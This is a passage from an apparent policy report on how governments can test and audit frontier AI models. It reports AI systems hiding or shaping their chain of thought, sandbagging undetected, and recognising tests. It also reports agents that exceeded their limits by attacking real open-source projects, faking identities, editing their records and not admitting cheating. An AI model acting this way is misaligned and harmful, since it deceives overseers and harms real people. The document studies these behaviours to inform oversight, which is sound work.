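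The researchers called the opportunity "fragile" and named several threats to it. The written reasoning may drift away from ordinary language if developers reward only correct answers, and the model may learn to hide some of its reasoning if they reward reasoning that looks acceptable. New architectures could also remove the need for models to write out their reasoning. The researchers asked developers to measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. When Astra's design became known, Gizmodo pointed out that Pachocki had co-written the paper.

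Experiments support the idea. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes tests of how well a second model, the monitor, can infer what the first one did. In one kind of test, the researchers plant a hint in a question, and the monitor has to judge whether the hint changed the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching actions and answers alone.

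Even when a model writes out its reasoning, outsiders may not see it. In May 2026, Ansari found that Anthropic could return the full reasoning to customers, while OpenAI returned only summaries and Google showed the reasoning in its console but not through its programming interface. A government that tests a model through an ordinary account may therefore have to rely on the developer's summary.

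### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI tested Astra with the suite from Guan and colleagues and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length, but it remained in a few tests. In some of those tests, planted information changed Astra's answer, but Astra gave an unrelated justification in its reasoning.

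Astra could also control what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models a problem and an instruction about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. In reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a mug, then answered correctly. OpenAI had earlier welcomed low scores on such tests as a sign that models might be unable to disguise their reasoning, but that reassurance no longer holds for Astra.

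When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. Monitors that saw its actions as well as its reasoning caught far more sabotage than those that saw only its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its working on a hard problem inside innocent text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stressed that these results came largely from tests in which the company had asked Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

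The evidence does not establish that the loops are the cause. Pachocki said OpenAI had limited the technique so that the reasoning stayed legible. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, offers a simpler explanation in an essay that the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 translated as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. He notes that a smaller model in the GPT-5.6 family used 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret.

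Raschka's account fits the shorter reasoning better than it fits the misleading justifications. To separate the two causes, someone would have to train comparable models with and without loops and give both the same tests. OpenAI could run that comparison, but a government that has access only to the finished model cannot.

### Should the law decide such questions?

The case for regulation is based on competition between developers. A company that keeps its model's reasoning readable pays for the extra computing, but everyone benefits from being able to investigate accidents. Olson argues in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma* that OpenAI has started a race by accepting less visibility for commercial gain. Several experts who spoke to Kahn were less worried about Astra than about the companies that might copy the technique and take it further.

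Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that readable reasoning was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications. In the Astra card, OpenAI promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that a model is aligned, and said it would share more about its approach in the following months. A regulator could ask what the limit is and who checks it.

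Writing a particular design into law would be a mistake, at least at present. A ban on loops would prohibit the eight-step model in the essay's example but allow an ordinary transformer with 1,000 layers, which could do far more hidden computation between written tokens. It would also allow a conventional model that had learned to write less. The ban might outlast its purpose if researchers found a reliable way to read a model's internal activity, or if written reasoning turned out to be a poor guide to what models do.

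A rule about results would be easier to keep up to date. A law could require developers to run monitorability tests, report a decline before release and justify any design that causes one. It might also cap the number of processing steps between readable tokens, whether these come from loops or from extra layers. To check compliance, a government would need the code or the weights, and some assurance that the inspected version was the one in use, because it could not count the steps by questioning the model.

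### OpenAI's proposal to measure prediction

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measurement that could be used to set another kind of limit. In an accompanying essay, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits that none would cross until their ability to monitor AI had reached a specified milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He suggested perplexity as one of the measures.

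Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model that solved open mathematical problems about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further major capabilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68.

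This measure may be better than computing power for pacing development, because it also reflects improvements in design. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, developers normally treat such figures as trade secrets, and no comparable ones from other laboratories are available.

The measure has serious gaps as a legal threshold. It covers only the first stage of training, and Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning in text greatly increases a model's ability without improving its score. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a newsletter analysis, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same despite nearly three years of progress between them. Scores also depend on the test text and on how each developer divides words into tokens. OpenAI used its own internal code as the test text, so a government could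 not reproduce the figures without both the code and the models.

The release does not reveal Astra's architecture. Perplexity does not measure whether anyone can read a model's reasoning, so a looped model and an ordinary one could have the same score.

### Designs that anyone can open

A government can examine the architecture of an open-weight model by downloading the weights and the code that runs them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described the design of its V3 model in detail. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, because it sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks. Inspectors can record which sub-networks process a request. Ansari found no large commercial provider that gives its customers this information.

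CAISI used this freedom in 2025 when it ran DeepSeek's models on its own servers. When CAISI used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. AISI can also test open-weight models without permission, and once it has downloaded a model, US officials cannot have that model withheld.

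Open weights give inspectors white-box access, but inspectors still can't freely choose the architecture, because the weights fit the design they were trained for and a major change would require extensive retraining. Tse, Galeev and colleagues also note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the process that produced the model.

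Another drawback of open release is that, unless the developer offers earlier access, a government gets the weights at the same time as everyone else, including people who want to remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer cannot take back an open release. If inspectors find a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

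Open-weight models have stayed fairly close behind the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that they were about three months behind on average, and AISI reported a gap of four to eight months that December. The gap can be larger for particular skills, such as finding unknown flaws in software.

### A model built by public institutions

A public body can choose a model's architecture if it builds the model itself. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. They chose the architecture, data and training method, and published them with the weights and intermediate checkpoints. They excluded websites that had opted out of AI training, even where the pages had been collected before the owners objected. They also changed the training objective to make the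 model less likely to repeat its training data word for word.

An inspector can follow Apertus from raw data to finished model and use search tools to trace an answer back to the training text. But Apertus was more than a year behind the leading systems when it appeared. It performed about as well on general tests as Meta's Llama models of 2024, and it lacked the long written reasoning on which the leading systems relied. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 6 × 10^24 training operations. That is below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

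Even a government that could afford to build a frontier model would understand only that model, and would still have to oversee the others that its citizens and businesses use.

Open models can at least help officials ask better questions about closed ones. Raschka discusses several looped designs, including Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model with open weights. A government laboratory could vary the number of loops in such a model and measure how its written reasoning changes. The laboratory would not learn from this how many loops Astra uses or what Astra computes in them.

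## Why can governments not test rare behaviour at scale?

An authority that cannot see a model's training data or verify its design can still test the model, and with enough tests it might not need to know much else. But the failures that worry governments most are rare. A few dozen tests will probably reveal a behaviour that occurs in one run out of ten, whereas a few hundred will almost certainly miss one that occurs once in a million runs.

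Casper and colleagues pointed out that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot prove that there are none. AISI has accepted this limit. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from the European think tank CFG, quotes AISI's statement that it will not designate any AI system as "safe".

### What a clean record is worth

Statistics can put a number on what a tester learns from a clean record. Suppose that a model fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

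(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were above that bound, n trials without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance the model is safe.

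After 122 clean runs, the bound is 3/122, or about 2.5%, so a model that fails once in 40 runs could plausibly pass. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers need three million clean runs. If one of those runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 in a million.

ChatGPT was already receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million would mean 2,500 failures a day.

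Small samples are much better at establishing what a model can do. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated, strongly defended company network that models had to break into. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. By the same formula in reverse, its true success rate in that test was probably at least 78%. A configuration error had given the model more initial access than AISI intended, so the figure applies only to that easier version.

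### The price of three million runs

At an assumed $10 a run, three million runs would cost $30 million, three times the American centre's annual budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill in Congress would raise the budget to $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year.

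The $10 figure is too high for a single question to a chatbot, which may cost a cent or less. A government could afford to ask three million such questions, though it would also have to pay for checking the answers. The figure is far too low for agents that work for hours. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the older GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

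Three million runs at $168 each would cost about $500 million. They would also take 46 million hours, or more than six months with 10,000 copies running at once. Obernolte's $100 million would buy about 600,000 runs, enough for a bound of one in 200,000 on the behaviour's rate. AISI's budget is larger, but it would not cover three million runs either.

Shorter runs would be cheaper but would test something different, because AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that saves money by ending a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. This works well for common behaviour, but if a rare failure has not yet occurred, the estimate stays at zero and can look stable long before there is enough evidence to show that the failure rate is below one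 in a million.

Car makers had the same problem with self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated from the US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more dangerous. This is the rule of three, applied to miles instead of trials. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

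Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove self-driving cars safe before they were sold. Companies have since accumulated much of their mileage by carrying passengers in a few cities at a time, and American regulators have required crash reports since 2021. AI developers gather a similar record as people use their models, but governments see very little of it.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

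The rule of three applies to real use only if the trials are a random sample of that use. In the water-company case, three million clean runs in English would not have shown how the model handled requests in the languages the developer's filter had missed.

Users also try things that no tester would think of. CFG reports that two researchers found ChatGPT answered certain odd terms with nonsense. When they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it defined the word "distribute". CFG also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying a million people have to use a model before its developer discovers some of what it can do.

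People who want a model to fail search for wordings that work. A skilled attacker might take an afternoon to find one that random sampling would hit once in a billion tries, and thousands of people could copy it the next day. AISI has built an automated method that finds wordings that unlock many kinds of harmful request, even in the best-defended systems. For deliberate misuse, the effort needed to find a failure is therefore more informative than how often it occurs by chance.

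Rare errors are even harder to count in agents. If an agent takes 1,000 steps in a run and has a one in 100,000 chance of a serious error at each, about 1% of runs will contain at least one. The steps aren't independent, though, because an agent that fails with one approach may try a more extreme one next. It also encounters websites, files and replies from people that the tester did not write.

### What AISI found in 122 runs

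On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. It had run seven models on them, 122 times in all, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools.

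According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

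The agents were trying to solve the task. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the intended limits, but some agents acted the same way even when they had what they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet.

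The seven models took unsanctioned action in 8% of runs overall, but that average is not very informative. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models had 44 runs in total, fewer than nine each on average. A model with no unsanctioned actions in nine runs could still have a failure rate as high as about 28%, so the study does not show that those five models were safer.

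The runs were also not independent. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these messages. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they should not count as 19 separate failures.

AISI cautions that it saw a few events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely the behaviour is under others. In its technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, AISI also says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

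AISI had not designed this evaluation to look for such behaviour, and general security monitoring caught it only afterwards. The institute is now searching past evaluations for similar cases that nobody noticed. Evaluators can therefore record no failures in a test where a rare one occurred.

Agents do not reliably help testers find such failures. AISI separately examined its cyber tests for cheating, which it defines as taking forbidden or out-of-scope actions to reach a goal. Every model it checked attempted this. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI also found models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

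### From an accident to a test

AISI then drew on earlier incidents to design a test for this kind of behaviour. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, it gave the model a security task in a simulated environment, again with the cyber filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

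Astra often sent a request for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets, which makes vague instructions a less likely explanation.

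AISI's test targeted a known weakness, so it could find a high rate without millions of runs. But the 29.2% rate comes from one tempting situation and is little guide to how often Astra would do this in ordinary work. GPT-5.5 had no failures, but if AISI ran each model 48 times, which would fit the other two percentages, GPT-5.5's true failure rate could still be about 6%.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. In one of them, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. A government with only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra was much better at staying within bounds, and one with only AISI's figures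 would have concluded the reverse.

### Getting more from a limited budget

Testers can sometimes estimate how often a model will fail without waiting for it to fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, proposes measuring how likely each test request is to produce a harmful response, even if it has not produced one. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. Engineers use similar statistics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

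The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), fit a straight line to the highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests. In a simplified example with invented figures, the tenth-worst of 1,000 test requests has a 10^−9 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst has a 10^−6 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, from 9 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by that factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a 10^−4 chance, and the worst of a million will have a chance of about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%. The test itself would probably have produced no harmful answers.

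The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as the test used, including for behaviours such as help with dangerous chemistry. But they assume that later requests resemble the ones in the test, so they don't cover attackers who adapt. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion chance by repeating a question, so a tester needs the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which many developers don't provide. The tester also needs realistic requests, which a developer can take from its logs but a government has to write itself.

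Using one AI model to audit another also saves money. With Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, a researcher writes a short description of a situation to explore. An auditing model then simulates the user and any tool responses, adapting its approach over many turns. Another model scores the transcripts, and a person reads those with the worst scores. An auditing model can try thousands of situations in the time a human team needs for a few dozen.

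Automated auditing suits government institutes well because it requires only black-box access and no developer logs. But the auditor searches for failures instead of sampling typical use, so finding a failure in 5% of its conversations does not mean that 5% of customers will see one. The auditor may also overlook some situations, and the scoring model may miss a failure or report one that did not happen.

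Replaying real usage gives a much better estimate of how often a failure occurs. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from its own internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Socket reports 54,218 tasks, with 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's rate was about one in 1,600, so a government that ran 122 of these tasks would have had only about a 7% chance of seeing a single serious flag. The system card also warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

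Governments cannot run this replay alone, because the developer has the logs. Researchers have published some collections of real conversations, such as WildChat, which contains a million exchanges with ChatGPT that users agreed to share. These are useful for testing chatbots, but they date from 2023 and 2024 and do not show how people use agents today. A government without the logs can ask the developer to run the replay, but it has to trust the developer's choice of tasks and definition of a serious flag.

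### When the model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently. AISI reported this as the main limitation of its September simulation.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. But when asked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 could tell test scenarios from real use. Without being asked, the Opus version mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Sonnet did, so a model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed one. The team could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5, which made it harder to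 check whether GPT-5 had noticed.

A model can also work out where it is from its surroundings. In another AISI experiment, staff ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software safely). Despite their countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

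Anthropic simulated a scenario in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved and tested two newer models in it. The newer models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still often enough to concern the company. Each time, they first stated that the environment was simulated. The test may therefore have overstated the danger, since they might have refused if they had thought the environment was real. A test could also understate the danger if a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

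More runs reduce the error that comes from chance, but not the error that comes from the model recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a failure rate of one in 10,000. Three million runs will give them a precise estimate of that figure, but it is a hundred times lower than the real rate. If the model recognises every test, they will see no failures.

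Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by using real tasks and realistic tools, but this again favours whoever has the logs. Access to the model's internal activity may also help testers judge whether it has recognised a test. A model's belief that nothing is real can itself be dangerous, because in AISI's July study the people the agent dealt with were real, whatever it believed.

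### Can any number of tests support a prediction?

Some researchers doubt that passing a test is useful evidence of how a model will behave in new situations. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that safety tests work for other products because a causal theory connects the test to later use. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, the laws of motion imply that it will also protect them at lower speeds. No such theory connects a language model's answer to one question with its answer to another.

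The researchers imagine a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. In the regulator's test, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. A toy that has learned to refuse only requests containing that word would pass the test, but it would still answer a child who asks for "instructions for building a bomb". The researchers add that full disclosure of the training data and architecture would not solve this, because nobody can tell from them which patterns the model relies on. Proving mathematically how a large model will behave is also infeasible. Even proving that a model will start a sentence with a capital letter for every possible input belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient method.

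This is a good argument against claims that a model will never fail. It is weaker against claims about how often a model fails, because the rule of three needs a random sample of the requests the model will receive, not an explanation of the model's behaviour. If the regulator had drawn several thousand requests from what children really say to the toy, many of the dangerous ones would have lacked the word "help", and the toy would have failed. Similarly, doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades on the strength of trials, without an agreed account of how it works.

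Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that drugs and cars also carry uncertainty, but say that when one causes harm, scientists can correct the theory behind the tests. They also point out that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes will end up fitting it to the test, and that this has happened even with hidden questions. A government can limit this overfitting by drawing a new sample each time and keeping it from the developer. This is one reason the EU's power to switch off a provider's logging during an evaluation matters.

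How closely future use will resemble the sample remains in dispute. For a spam filter or a customer-service chatbot, last month's requests are probably a good guide to next month's, so a regulator could defend a statement such as "fewer than one failure in 10,000 requests of this kind, for this version, with 95% confidence". The resemblance is much weaker for an agent with open internet access or a model that criminals are trying to misuse.

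Where a malfunction would be too grave, Stanovsky and colleagues would require a human to oversee and approve the model's actions, however well it performs in tests. They would allow lower-risk uses with warning labels. The approval requirement suits a system that makes a few recommendations a day, provided the person does not approve them all without checking. An agent that works for 15 hours without stopping gives its supervisor far more decisions to check, and many of them make sense only to someone who has followed the earlier steps.

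## How much more does an inspector find with deeper access?

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that tested whether inspectors could discover an objective that a model's makers had deliberately hidden. The researchers trained a language model to seek high scores from the program that graded its answers, even when that program rewarded the wrong things, and to avoid admitting this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

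*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which three of four teams inspecting a model found what they were looking for. Goyal and colleagues report that inspectors with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that failed could only query the model through an API.

The successful teams studied the model's internal activity, tried to provoke it into revealing itself and searched its training data. They had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show which mattered more. Only one team worked without them, and it may have failed because it was less skilled or less lucky. Later experiments have varied access more carefully, with more mixed results.

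### Access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues wanted to know how much of an auditor's success depends on access, and how much on other resources. For each audit they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They then measured how its accuracy changed as they gave it more of three things:

- access, meaning how much of the model's working the probe received: first the answer, then the probabilities or raw score behind it, then the model's hidden layers, from the output back towards the input
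- data, meaning the number of queries or recorded replies
- computing power, meaning the size of the probe

They ran every combination 64 times, with different random starting points.

One audit estimated whether a model treats two groups differently. The fairness gap is the difference between the model's average prediction for one group and its average prediction for the other:

gap = |average for group A − average for group B|

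The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, with gaps of many sizes. The probe estimated each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes. Access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Suppose a recruitment tool accepts 60% of one group and 50% of another. If an inspector submits 50 applications from each group, the estimate of the gap will typically be off by around 10 percentage points through chance alone. With 5,000 from each group, the typical error falls to about one point. Because the gap is a fact about the tool's outputs, examining its hidden layers would add little.

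In another audit, the probe had to detect a dishonest developer. When the auditor submitted a query, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and measured success with AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

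A probe that received only the model's predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. On average, the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it preserved more information about what the model had received. Extra queries helped probes with deeper access, up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely made a difference.

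Even with every layer, the average was only about 0.7. The method also depends on the developer passing on genuine internal activity. Faking several consistent layers should be harder than faking one answer, as Goyal and colleagues argue, but an inspector who runs the model herself does not have to rely on that difficulty.

### Detecting lies in large language models

The last of the three audits used real language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

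Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when trained on 3,000 transcripts. But results varied considerably by model. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, where full access added 0.21. A rule that gave inspectors enough access to one of these models might give them too little access to the other.

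The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new ones. In one of the new settings, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it normally gave, and the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Adding transcripts usually made the probes slightly worse on new lies, and adding layers did the same in some settings. The probes may have learned to detect a model that had been told to lie, rather than lies in general.

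This is a serious limitation for a government, because inspectors seldom know in advance how a model might deceive them. A detector that scores 0.99 in a laboratory could be almost useless against the kind of deception a model actually uses.

### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues also drew curves connecting combinations of resources that give the same audit quality. Where more queries can make up for less access, the two are "fungible", and the curve shows how many more queries are needed for a given reduction in access. Where a curve runs parallel to one resource's axis, more of that resource does not improve the audit.

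In lie detection, for example, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave a score of 0.90, while 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92. Thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer, so a developer that refused to reveal its model's internal activity could offer many more transcripts instead, and the inspector would lose little. With one hidden layer, 3,000 transcripts gave 0.98.

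In the manipulation audit, more queries could not make up for limited access. An inspector who received only predictions did as badly with 1,400 queries as with one.

These exchange rates are rough. The curves use the best of the 64 runs, which the researchers selected by performance on the test itself. An inspector has no answer key, so cannot pick the best run this way. The probes also learned from examples already labelled as honest or dishonest, which a government would first have to obtain. The models in the fairness and manipulation audits had fewer than 60 artificial neurons. None of the three audits tested the value of training data or of retraining a model.

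### Retraining a model to find out what it knows

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of recovering knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. One is to search for inputs that bring it out. The other is to modify the model, either by changing its internal activity or by training it a little further to alter its weights.

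Researchers started from Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. They applied eight methods of "unlearning", which aim to delete such knowledge and leave the rest of the model intact. After the most successful method, the model answered 26% correctly, about what guessing would achieve. The best of five input-based attacks raised this only to 28%, but the best modification of the model itself raised it to 66%.

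An inspector who could only send the model inputs would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but retraining the model would have shown that nearly all of it was still there.

The same pattern held in 64 of 65 versions of the model, where the better of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much as the best input-based attack. AISI then tried attacks of its own that most of the team had not seen, and retraining did at least as well in 60 versions. Adding the results of modification tests also improved predictions of how a model would fare against its worst input-based attack, raising the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

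For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single update to the weights raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. One update is unlikely to teach a model a field of biology from scratch, so the retraining probably recovered information that was already in the model. Some of the gains may still come from new learning, since part of the retraining used biology papers.

Retraining can also make a closed model look more dangerous than it is. If customers cannot alter the weights, nobody outside the company can currently get the retrained model behind the 66% figure. That figure still matters to a government because the weights might leak, or someone might later find a prompt that has the same effect as retraining.

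All 65 versions came from one fairly small model, so the exact proportions may not hold for other models. The researchers repeated the comparison on nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and retraining again tended to beat the input-based attacks. A newer and broader benchmark, *TamperBench* (2026), runs nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models.

### Catching a model that underperforms on purpose

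A model might perform worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. If it sandbagged on a test for dangerous abilities, a government could approve it on false grounds. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports the results of a contest that AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic staged to find out whether inspectors would notice.

A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on at least one test unless they received a secret signal, and three were honest. The red team also gave some models of each kind harmless quirks, such as switching languages, to mislead the inspectors. The inspectors, a "blue team" of similar size, received the weights of all five models and had to identify the underperformers.

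In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 hours reading transcripts, questioning the models and examining their internal activity, but it could not retrain them. It classified one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and the only model it declared fit for release was one of the two that were sandbagging.

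Measurements of internal activity had pointed towards the model the team missed, but they also reacted to harmless quirks in other models, so the team did not rely on them. An inspector may therefore have the right evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could retrain the models. It caught the underperformer it had missed and cleared one of the honest models. But it became less certain about the other underperformer, so its final score was still two out of five. It ran out of time to retrain every model on every test, and later analysis suggested that doing so would probably have let it catch the other underperformer too.

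Retraining was better at removing underperformance than at proving it. When the researchers showed either of the two models a single correct answer from the relevant test, its full ability returned. But honest models sometimes improved too, so a higher score did not prove deception.

For many government decisions, the higher score may be enough. An official deciding whether a model can help someone attack a water company needs to know the model's full ability, whatever the reason it did badly at first. Proof of sandbagging matters more when the official is deciding whether to trust the model or its developer.

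These findings have three limitations. The blue team took its correct answers from a stronger model, but the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to draw on, so human experts would have to write the answers. Models trained to underperform may also be easier to restore to full performance than a model that developed that behaviour on its own. Taylor and colleagues add that ten models, including five from a trial round, and one team of inspectors are too few to estimate how reliable any method is.

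### When better questions beat internal tools

In the largest comparison of auditing tools so far, tools that query the model did best. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The researchers also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours.

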